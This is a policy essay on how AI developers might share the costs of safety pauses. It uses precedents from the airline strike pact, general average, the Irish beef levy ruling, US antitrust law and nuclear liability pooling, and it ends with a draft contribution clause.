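Northwest gained the most. Strikes had shut it down about one day in every ten since 1960, according to Time, and during one strike it received enough in benefits to make a profit. United paid the most. *Labor Policy and the Airlines' Mutual Aid Pact*, a 1975 comment in the Washington University Law Quarterly, reports that United had working capital of $17.5 million at the end of 1970 and estimated that it would have had $47.2 million, almost $30 million more, without the pact.

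Any member could withdraw. National and Continental both left in 1961. Continental rejoined in 1962 and left again at the end of 1966. National rejoined in late 1969, when the members were seeking the Board's approval for higher benefits, and soon afterwards had a four-month strike. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a pause fund that admitted new members at any time would attract developers that already expected to stop.

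### Whether the payments prolonged strikes

Payments to a struck airline reduce what it loses each day of the strike. Suppose a strike costs an airline $1 million a day, and holding out for another week would save it $4 million in wages. Without help, it would lose $7 million to save $4 million, so it would settle. If its rivals covered half the loss, the week would cost it only $3.5 million, so it would hold out.

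The unions argued that this was happening. The law judge's decision, which the 1975 comment cites, included these results for airlines during strikes after the 1969 changes:

| Airline | Length of strike | Share of operations still running | Result during the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 5 months | 29% | $17.9 million profit before tax |
| National | 4 months | None | $810,000 profit |
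| Mohawk | 3 months | None | $29,000 profit |
| TWA | 2 days | 25% | $879,000 loss |

The airlines replied that any profit made during a strike should be compared with the profit they would normally have earned by flying. They also counted losses after the strike: the cost of restarting, missing advance bookings and passengers who had got used to another airline. On this basis the Board found that members still had strong financial reasons to settle. It also noted that few negotiations between 1968 and 1971 had ended in strikes.

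The airlines were right about the comparison, but their argument shows only that they still had reasons to settle, not that those reasons were as strong as before the payments. The Board also took the estimates of normal profits and later losses from the airlines themselves, and Bazelon wished it had addressed the problems in making such estimates. TWA's own figures are awkward for the airlines' case, because it estimated that it would have lost $1,687,000 over the same two days without a strike, and it lost about half that with one.

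The lengths of the strikes are less clear evidence. Cimini lists 15 stoppages for which members used the pact between 1958 and 1969, counting a strike against several airlines as one. The median length was 19 days before the members introduced the guaranteed minimum of 25 percent in 1962 and 11 days afterwards, so the minimum had no obvious effect. The four- and five-month strikes at National and Northwest, which followed the increase to 50 percent, were longer than any on the list. But airlines that expected long disputes also had the most to gain from joining and from asking for higher benefits. For a similar reason, *Strike Insurance and Labor Earnings*, a statistical study of the pact's effect on pay, models membership as a choice.

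John Baitsell, in a 1966 book quoted by Cimini, doubted that the pact necessarily prolonged strikes, partly because payments did not cover an airline's actual losses, but he wrote before the members doubled the minimum payment. The law judge found no proof that higher benefits had prolonged any particular strike, but saw a substantial danger that they would. Unterberger and Koziara studied all twenty years of payments and strikes for *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance* (1980) and concluded that the pact appeared to have brought "escalated costs and benefits and longer strikes, but little else". On balance, the more generous version probably prolonged strikes, but by an unknown amount.

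### How Congress ended it

The pilots' union lost its campaign against airline deregulation but won on the pact. The House bill would have banned such agreements altogether, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 1425*. The final law, the Airline Deregulation Act (U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-504*, 1978), cancelled the existing pact on 24 October 1978 and allowed new ones only on strict terms. A struck airline could receive no more than 60 percent of its direct operating expenses, for no more than eight weeks, and nothing for losses in the first 30 days. It also had to accept binding arbitration if the strikers asked for it. According to the union's own account, ALPA's *Legislative and Political Report*, the result made the pact impractical to continue. The same terms remain in the U.S. Code's *Section 42111* for airlines flying abroad.

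The airlines had paid the highest rate at the start of a strike, but Congress ruled out payment for the first 30 days. An AI fund with the same rule would pay nothing for OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 and would cover only the last 12 days of a six-week delay like Anthropic's. That would suit fund managers worried about false claims, but it would discourage the short precautionary stops that developers are most likely to make.

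The arbitration rule is more useful for AI. It prevented an airline from collecting from its rivals while deciding for itself how long to hold out. A pause fund could similarly pay only developers that let an outside evaluator decide when they had met the conditions for resuming.

### Three developers and one pause

The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. Suppose Firms A, B and C earn $5 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion a month. Firm A withdraws its best model for a month and loses $2 billion in sales. Customers take $1.2 billion of that to Firm B and $0.3 billion to Firm C, and the remaining $0.5 billion goes unspent. The table shows each firm's gain or loss under different rules, ignoring the cost of serving customers.

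| $ billion | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | −2.00 | +1.20 | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| A's whole loss shared by revenue | −1.00 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Diverted revenue returned | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Diverted revenue returned, remaining loss shared by revenue | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

The second row treats A's lost sales like jettisoned cargo. Firm B contributes 40 percent of the $2 billion loss, or $0.8 billion, and Firm C contributes $0.2 billion. Both still profit overall because they gained more from A's absence than they pay. Firm A, which made the sacrifice, loses $1 billion, and the other two would gain if it made another.

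When cargo is jettisoned from a ship, the owner's loss equals the group's loss. Here A has lost $2 billion but the group has lost only $0.5 billion. Applying general average to A's loss leaves the rivals with part of their gain. Applying it to the group's loss, as in the last row, costs each firm exactly 5 percent of its monthly revenue, which is the equal treatment the rule aims for at sea.

The third row follows the airlines' original design. Firm B doesn't have to agree that A's model was dangerous, because B gives up only money that it would not have had without the pause. This would avoid much of the argument over whether a disaster was coming. In the last row, B and C pay for safety with their own money, so they would want evidence of the danger, but the sum in dispute is only $0.25 billion.

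The rules also affect how long A stays away. Suppose A could safely finish its repairs a month sooner by spending more on engineers and testing. Without payments, it has a strong reason to rush. It would spend up to $2 billion to return a month early, even though $1.5 billion of the sales it recovered would come from B and C. If B and C return the diverted revenue, another month away costs A $0.5 billion, the same as it costs the group. If they also share the remaining loss, the month costs A only $0.25 billion, so it would refuse to spend $0.4 billion to save the group $0.5 billion.

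Returning diverted revenue removes A's reason to resume early, but sharing the remaining $0.5 billion cost gives A a reason to prolong the pause. Sharing that cost also makes A more willing to pause, since all three firms benefit from the safety and A would otherwise bear the whole amount. The airlines faced the same trade-off when they added a guaranteed minimum to the windfall payments.

### Measuring what the rivals gained

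Diverted revenue was easier to measure for airlines than it would be for AI developers. The Board controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly each route, so a grounded airline's passengers had few alternatives, all at known prices. AI developers set their own prices and launch new products every few months. Suppose Firm B's revenue rises from $4 billion to $5.4 billion during Firm A's pause. If B would have grown by 5 percent anyway, it gained $1.2 billion from the pause. If it would have grown by 10 percent, it gained $1 billion, so B would naturally claim the faster growth in order to hand over less.

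Costs matter too, because B should not have to hand over money it spent serving A's customers. If B and C spend 40 cents to earn each extra dollar, they make a combined profit of $0.9 billion on their $1.5 billion of extra revenue. Firm A's loss depends on how much it saves while its model is off. If it also saves 40 cents on each lost dollar, its profit falls by $1.2 billion. The $0.9 billion from its rivals covers most of this, leaving $0.3 billion to share, of which A bears $0.15 billion. If A has rented its chips on a long contract and saves nothing, its profit falls by the full $2 billion. That leaves $1.1 billion to share, of which A bears $0.55 billion.

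A pausing developer would probably cut its expenses by less than a struck airline. In 1966 a 43-day strike grounded five airlines, and Time's *Airlines Back to Work Through an Open Gate* put their lost revenue at $335 million but their lost profit at about $28 million, roughly 8% of that revenue. The airlines saved money by not paying strikers and by laying off some 42,500 other employees. A developer would keep paying its staff because it needs them to fix the model.

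Rivals would have a reason to overstate their costs, just as A would have a reason to overstate its loss. If they had to hand over all the profit, they would also be less keen to serve A's customers. Firm B might serve those customers last when computing power was short, and some would go to a company outside the fund. Letting B keep a tenth of the profit would give it a reason to serve them, at a modest cost to A.

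### Customers who never return

Some customers stay with their new supplier. The airlines counted this long-term loss of traffic among the costs that strike payments did not cover. The loss could be worse for an AI developer, because a business that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model would have to redo that work to switch back.

If a fifth of the $1.5 billion in monthly sales that moved to Firms B and C never returns, A loses $0.3 billion a month after its model is back. Over two years it loses $7.2 billion, more than three times the sales it lost during the pause. A fund that stopped paying on the day the model returned would cover none of this loss. But B and C could reasonably object to paying for two years, since by then they would have kept those customers by serving them well.

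The contract would have to set a cut-off in advance. With a six-month limit, B and C would return up to $1.8 billion of the later revenue, minus their costs, and A would bear the rest of the loss. Shorter limits would be easier to audit but would do less for a company that mainly fears losing its customers for good.

### If all three pause together

Now suppose all three firms withdraw their best models and each loses 40 percent of its sales. Firm A loses $2 billion, B loses $1.6 billion and C loses $0.4 billion. None of them has gained customers from the others, so there is no diverted revenue to return. Sharing the combined $4 billion loss by revenue would assign each firm the amount it has already lost, so no money would change hands. Payments would be due only if some firms lost a larger share of their revenue than others.

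The airlines came close to this situation twice. In February 1961 flight engineers struck five members at once, and the 1966 strike grounded four members and National, which was then outside the pact. Both times, the members still flying could pass on their gains. By 1966 the pact also guaranteed a minimum payment, but the cap on supplements limited how much more those members had to contribute. Delta, a major domestic airline, had stayed out of the pact, so it owed nothing for any stranded passengers it carried.

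A joint AI pause would have the same gap. If a quarter of the $4 billion went to Firm D, which had never joined the fund, D would keep the $1 billion in extra sales. Firms A, B and C could still share their losses, but they could not recover any of that money from D.

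## Competition law: the Irish beef levy and the lawsuit over an AI slowdown

The airlines could legally pay a grounded rival because a regulator had exempted their pact from antitrust law. In 2002 a group of Irish beef processors designed a comparable fund without an exemption, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice (ECJ) ruled that the fund's object was to restrict competition. A fund for AI developers would face the same objection. Four AI companies are already defending a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

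### Paying beef processors to close

Ireland's beef processors could handle far more cattle than they received. In 1998 a study for the Irish government and the industry recommended that the number of processors be cut from 20 to between four and six, and that those that stayed compensate those that left. The next year, a ministerial task force recommended a compensation fund. In 2002 the ten main processors, which had about 93 percent of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to run such a fund.

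The ECJ's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) describes a plan for some Irish beef processors to close, removing about 25 percent of the industry's capacity, or 420,000 cattle a year. Those that stayed would pay for the closures through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it. A processor that usually slaughtered 60,000 cattle and took on 20,000 more would pay €120,000 on its usual volume and €220,000 on the additional cattle.

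The processors that left would shut down their plants for good. They could sell the equipment abroad, or to the remaining processors for use as backup or spare parts. They also promised not to process beef on the same land for five years and not to compete in Ireland for two years.

Ireland's Competition Authority asked the High Court to block the plan in 2003 and lost in 2006. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the ECJ whether the plan restricted competition "by object", meaning that it was harmful enough by its nature that an authority would not have to prove its effects. The ECJ held that it did.

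BIDS had argued that total output would not fall, because the remaining processors could meet all the demand. It added that up to 90 percent of that demand came from outside Ireland and that four large retailers could resist higher prices at home. The decisive point for the ECJ was that the plan encouraged competitors to withdraw. Without the plan, the processors could have improved their profits only by competing harder or by merging. The Court said European law forbids coordination that "deliberately substitutes practical cooperation between undertakings for the risks of competition". The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that competitors' agreements to cut capacity or production are among the most serious restrictions of competition.

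The Court also criticised the €11 levy. BIDS described it as the price of acquiring the departing processors' customers, but the Court thought it would discourage the remaining processors from growing. If a processor made €15 on each extra animal, for example, the levy would leave it €4. A rule that returns diverted revenue to a pausing AI developer would similarly discourage its rivals from growing. The €2 levy was also criticised, because it let the processors share the cost of concentrating the market.

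A court could consider the processors' wish to rescue their industry and the time limits on their promises only when deciding whether the plan qualified for an exemption. The Irish Supreme Court sent that question back to the High Court in 2009, and BIDS abandoned its claim in 2011 before the High Court had decided.

Unlike the beef plan, an AI pause would be temporary and would aim to protect the public. Under European law, those differences would probably matter only in deciding whether the pause qualified for an exemption. The developers would have to show that the agreement brought benefits, that consumers received a fair share of them, that every restriction was indispensable and that substantial competition remained. The last condition would be hard to meet if every frontier developer joined.

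### From the July statement to the lawsuit

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, the companies' discussions, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

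Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements "in restraint of trade". The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for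 an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven losses).

Suppose that 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month for six months, and a jury found that the slowdown had made the service worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber would have lost $6, for a total of $60 million, which antitrust law would triple to $180 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from one company. Under a 1981 Supreme Court decision, *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials*, that company could not make the others contribute, as it could under general average.

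The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object, in words Huamani quotes, to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". On this view, Anthropic's training delay in November was lawful if Anthropic decided on it alone, although the plaintiffs could cite it as evidence that the companies were carrying out their agreement.

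### What the subscribers would have to prove

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. Competitors do not break section 1 just by behaving alike, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

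Those statements are ambiguous. An executive can endorse a rival's essay without promising to delay a product. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, but it could equally show that he thought they could not begin coordinating without one. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption sounds worse for the defence, but his full statement was that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could mean safety testing without any limit on pace.

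Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more, because it shows that three of the companies were talking before the essay appeared. But they could have been discussing security or test methods. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, a commentary written by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), notes that SpaceXAI seems less closely connected to these talks than the other defendants. That would be a reason to treat its case separately.

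The other difficulty is proving harm. The plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay, when subscribers had hardly had time to receive a worse service. To calculate damages, they would have to estimate how quickly the models would have improved without the alleged agreement. An average adjuster assessing a developer's lost lead would face much the same problem. Harm is easier to prove for an injunction because the plaintiffs need only show that it is threatened. No ruling had been reported as of early December 2026.

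### Two ways of judging an agreement

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. A smaller group, including price fixing and most agreements to limit output, is illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn these agreements without considering their justification.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. He also points out that the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause more effective are evidence that proves an agreement exists. A fund would have the same problem, because its members would have signed a contract and transferred money. The *Buist* plaintiffs have to infer an agreement from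 essays and social media posts.

A court might still apply the rule of reason. Courts sometimes do this when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry needs some cooperation to offer its product at all. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can play one another. A developer could argue that AI products also need common safety rules, but the comparison seems weak because competitors have sold AI models for years without agreeing to pause.

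Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But the engineers had also invoked public safety, and a court that followed the decision closely would let Congress decide when competition is too dangerous.

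The form of the pause matters too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the four versions of a pause set out in *Coordinated Pausing*. The first two columns of the table summarise that assessment, and the third covers what a cost-sharing fund would change.

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk without payments | Effect of adding payments |
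|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low, since there is no agreement | Creates an agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Adds a reward for stopping |
| Each developer signs with the same outside auditor | Uncertain, since one firm's failed test stops another's work | Links the competitors financially |
| A law requires the pause | None for obeying the law | Needs its own legal authority |

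The first row poses a problem for general average. A unilateral pause is the safest kind under antitrust law, but if rivals promised to pay the company that paused, the pause would no longer be entirely unilateral.

### Pay for producing less, or part of a safety agreement

A hostile lawyer would describe the fund as companies paying a competitor to stay off the market. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies had sold competing bar exam courses in Georgia. One withdrew, and the other agreed to pay it $100 for each student enrolled and 40 percent of revenue above $350 a student. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face.

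Returning diverted revenue looks uncomfortably similar to the beef levy. The absent company receives money from its competitor's sales, and the competitor has less reason to pursue those sales. The arrangement differs in that a pausing developer intends to return, and the payments stop when it does. But the ECJ gave little weight to time limits, and an American court applying the per se rule would not consider them.

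A contribution towards documented cash costs would be easier to defend, particularly if it did not depend on how many customers a rival gained. In the earlier example of Firm A's training delay, Firm B would owe $0.18 billion however many of A's customers it won, so it would have just as much reason to compete for them. Firm A would still bear nine-tenths of the loss it claimed, so the payment would be hard to describe as a bribe.

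The Supreme Court considered the size of such payments in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). A drug company had settled patent suits by paying makers of cheaper versions of its drug, which agreed to delay their products. The Court applied the rule of reason and said that a large, unexplained payment could indicate harm to competition, while one that reflected saved legal costs or genuine services might be justified. A fund could use this reasoning to defend payments that matched invoices. Payments for a lost technical lead would be large and hard to explain, because nobody can measure the lead reliably.

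The members' other defence would be that the payments are a minor part of a larger, legitimate agreement. In guidelines they have since withdrawn, the US antitrust agencies said they would apply the rule of reason to a restriction "reasonably related to the integration and reasonably necessary" to achieve its benefits. Integration meant that the companies were genuinely combining some of their work. Four developers would have a good case if they jointly tested their models, shared the results and divided the bill, but not if they only stopped selling and divided the losses, because they would not have combined any work.

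The members would find it harder to show that the fund is necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and both have since paused training without payments from rivals. Plaintiffs would cite this to argue that developers can cooperate on safety and make short pauses without a fund. The members would have a better argument for longer measures, such as the 60- to 90-day wait that Anthropic has not adopted on its own.

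Cost sharing could also restrict output less than a coordinated pause, in which all developers stop. If one developer stops and the others help pay for it, customers can still buy from the others. Members could present the fund as the less harmful option, but this would help only if a court first accepted that some form of pause was legitimate.

Operating the fund would create a further risk. An adjuster needs figures on costs, sales and expected growth, and competitors could use one another's figures to coordinate prices. The members could reduce this risk by sending their figures to an independent adjuster who told each member only what it owed.

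### Routes to permission

The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say how it expects to respond. It could also issue general guidance with the Federal Trade Commission. The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in December 2024 included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to cause harm. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. Another covered research partnerships that faced at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers would probably have qualified for neither, because their combined market share was too large and they had too few outside rivals.

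By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, urged them to judge safety testing and standards under the rule of reason, with safe harbours where appropriate. Such guidance would make an agency lawsuit less likely, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, and a later administration could change it.

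The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers partial protection. It directs courts to apply the rule of reason to research joint ventures. If the partners notify the government, it also limits plaintiffs to their actual losses, so the $180 million in the earlier example would fall to $60 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict members' supply of products. It also excludes exchanges of information about costs and sales that the venture does not reasonably require. A joint testing programme could qualify, but a pause probably could not. Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review.

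Congress could instead copy the exemption it created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would let AI developers exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. The draft does not mention pauses. Members of a fund might argue that payments to a pausing company count as assistance, but a judge might doubt that a bill about exchanging help allows competitors to stop selling. A fund would need an exemption that explicitly covered both the pause and the payments.

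If a law required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. To protect a cost-sharing fund as well, the law would have to authorise or impose the contributions, because otherwise the developers would still have chosen to share the costs among themselves. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies, and President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation.

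The White House accord of 29 September 2026 cannot by itself create an exemption, because an exemption requires a statute. Even if officials decline to sue, subscribers and states still can. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), major oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices and argued that government officials had known of the programme. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval from officials would not have given the companies immunity, because they had not followed the approval procedure set by Congress. Encouragement from a minister's own task force likewise did not protect the Irish processors' plan.

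Government direction can protect companies from antitrust claims when a statute provides for it. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An AI fund might qualify if officials found that uncontrolled models threatened national defence and approved the terms in advance. Approval would not cover earlier agreements, including any made in September.

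### Whether a slowdown would protect the largest firms

Hawley worried that an exemption would let the largest AI companies collude and stifle competition. Leading companies might welcome a slower race because it would preserve their positions and save them money. They could also write safety rules that smaller companies could not afford to follow. The beef plan shows how an agreement can shut out newcomers, since it kept existing plants from anyone who might have used them to compete. A compulsory fund could also shut them out if they had to help pay for the incumbents' pauses before earning anything.

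The usual reply is that a pause at the frontier hurts the leader most. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Both arguments can be right, because they may be about different kinds of slowdown.

Suppose a leading developer's models score 100 on a measure of capability and a follower's score 80, and each gains 5 points a month. If both agree to halve their speed, the leader keeps its 20-point lead, and the follower needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's current level. If they agree instead that nobody may exceed 110, the leader reaches the limit in two months and the follower in six, after which they remain level until the limit rises.

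A limit on capability is therefore easier to defend against the charge of entrenchment, particularly if companies below the limit owe nothing to the fund and can still recruit the leader's customers. Customers would still have to wait for better models, so the *Buist* complaint would still apply. The leader would also find the limit harder to accept, because it would lose its advantage. It might agree if the others compensated it, but those payments would be the hardest to justify under antitrust law.

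## Adding a contribution clause to a coordinated pause

Even with an antitrust exemption, the members of a fund would have to agree on when to stop work, when to start again and who pays. Existing plans for coordinated pauses cover stopping and restarting in some detail, so developers could add a clause on payment to one of them.

### From a failed test to a restart

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published an early plan of this kind, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. The pause begins when a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone develop a biological weapon. The developer stops training that model and stops developing and releasing similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar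 models. Meanwhile the first developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test it failed.

The plan has four versions. The last column of the table describes how members could collect money under each version, a question Alaga and Schuett do not discuss.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | How members could collect a contribution |
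|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | No means of collecting |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | A claim under the contract |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | A claim under each developer's contract |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Only if the law provides for it |

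Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising, because it would work better than public pressure and developers might accept it. Eventually they want a legal requirement. They acknowledge that a pause might cost a developer "millions or even billions of dollars in revenue" and weaken its market position, and think developers might accept that risk only if their main competitors also took part. A forum reply, *Response to Coordinated pausing*, likewise warns that developers afraid of falling behind would need a clear justification for the cost.

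Having competitors pause too would reduce the cost of a pause but not make it equal for every developer. The developer whose model failed has to investigate and repair it, while its competitors stop only their similar models and, as Alaga and Schuett expect, will probably want to resume sooner. A contribution clause would matter because one developer usually stops more of its work, and for longer. If every developer lost the same proportion of its revenue, the clause would require no payments.

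### Moving chips instead of switching them off

A pause costs less if the chips keep earning money. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company may use for capabilities research. This covers training stronger models and the experiments and data that go into them. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. In the paper's example, the company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent.

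Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish them where a false statement carries legal liability, for example in their financial reports. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise continue forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

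Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. The same group estimated two to three days for Anthropic's training delay. The cap would do far more because it would restrict nearly all capabilities research and last longer than six weeks. But Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

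Withdrawing a product reduces sales immediately, but shifting chips to serving customers might increase them. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of the computing bill went on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Each dollar of computing used for customers therefore brought in more than $5. In Larsen and Dean's example, the computing power that serves customers grows to 2.7 times what it was. If average revenue per unit of that computing power fell by 60 percent, total revenue would still rise slightly.

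Developers would probably find buyers for the new capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But if several large developers moved their chips at once, prices would fall, and customers might pay less for models that were no longer improving quickly.

A developer that spends most of its computing budget on research, instead of moving those chips to serving customers, presumably expects to earn more from better models later than from extra customers now. The cap would therefore reduce its future profit even if this year's revenue rose. But part of that profit would come from beating its rivals to the next model, and the developer would lose less of that part if the cap applied to its rivals too.

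### How nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents

American law makes nuclear operators contribute after an accident at another operator's reactor, even though that operator, unlike a shipowner, holds no cargo as security for their payment.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance for damage to the public. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors cover the excess, paying the same amount per reactor up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the limit as about $158.0 million per reactor and counts 95 reactors, so the operators could owe about $15.0 billion in total. The damaged reactor's own insurance brings the money available to about $15.5 billion. The American Nuclear Society gives about $16.1 billion, apparently because it includes a 5 percent surcharge.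 Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023) calculates that the limit with the surcharge is about $165.9 million per reactor.

Operators pay only if an accident happens. They pay no more than $24.714 million a year for each reactor, so paying the basic $158 million would take seven instalments. The government must adjust the limits for inflation at least every five years. The current amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023).

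The pool can collect because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) requires the licensees of large plants to maintain this financial protection, so an operator cannot stay outside the pool and keep running its reactor. A government could similarly require any developer that trains or sells frontier models to belong to a pause fund. Developers that set up a fund by themselves could not impose this requirement on one another.

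Price-Anderson compensates the victims of an accident. If an operator discovered a faulty valve and shut down for a month to replace it, its warning might prevent an accident at the other 94 reactors, but the pool would not compensate the operator for lost electricity sales. AI developers could copy the way the pool collects money, but they would need a different rule for paying it out.

### A draft clause

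The members could add the following terms to an agreement with a shared auditor, called the evaluator here. The terms assume an antitrust exemption that covers both the pause and the payments.

> **Declaration.** Any member may declare a pause in its own work, with immediate effect. Only the evaluator may require other members to pause.

Like a ship's master, a developer could act first and settle any dispute later. But because the developer would also be claiming the money, the evaluator would have 14 days to confirm that the pause qualifies. If the evaluator decided that it didn't, cost sharing would stop, but the developer could still claim for those 14 days if it had acted reasonably given what it knew.

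Allowing only the evaluator to stop other developers deals with a different abuse. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and that a lagging one might do so to catch up. Under this term, a developer acting alone could stop only itself.

> **Trigger.** A pause qualifies if a model fails a test agreed in advance and the evaluator finds that other members' models have the same dangerous capability or will probably have it soon. A pause does not qualify if a government ordered it or the member's negligence made it necessary.

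The failed test corresponds to the storm in general average, and the finding about other members' models shows that all members share the danger. Members would have to draw up the list before any of them knew whose model would fail first. The exclusion for government orders follows *Ralli v. Troop*, and the one for fault follows the New Jason clause.

This trigger is narrow. Anthropic's delay in November would qualify only if one of its models had failed a listed test. A developer that wanted more time for security without a failed test would have to pay for the delay alone. A broader trigger would cover other useful precautions, but it would also let a developer whose product was late for other reasons call the delay a safety measure.

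> **Losses.** The members share the cost of idle chips, salaries for staff who are waiting or have moved to safety work, refunds required by contract, and tests whose results go to every member. A claimant must first offer its idle chips to customers and may claim only the chip costs that this income does not cover. The members do not share the cost of a lost technical lead, a lower share price, or damages owed to outsiders.

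Most of this follows the rules for port-of-refuge expenses, and the refunds resemble lost freight. Those rules would favour leaving staff idle, so covering staff who move to safety work fills a gap. The duty to offer the chips to customers applies the Rule Paramount's test of reasonableness to Larsen and Dean's plan, since leaving chips idle is rarely reasonable when customers are waiting for them.

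Lost sales are left out because they are hard to measure and payments for them carry the greatest antitrust risk. If an antitrust exemption expressly allowed such payments, rivals could first return the profit on the sales they gained and then share the remaining loss, as in the airline example.

> **Shares.** Each member, including the claimant, bears the allowed costs in proportion to its AI revenue over the previous four quarters. In any year, no member pays the others more than 0.5 percent of its AI revenue over those quarters.

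The limit copies the airlines' first cap on supplementary payments. Using revenue from before the pause also keeps a member's share the same if that member wins the claimant's customers.

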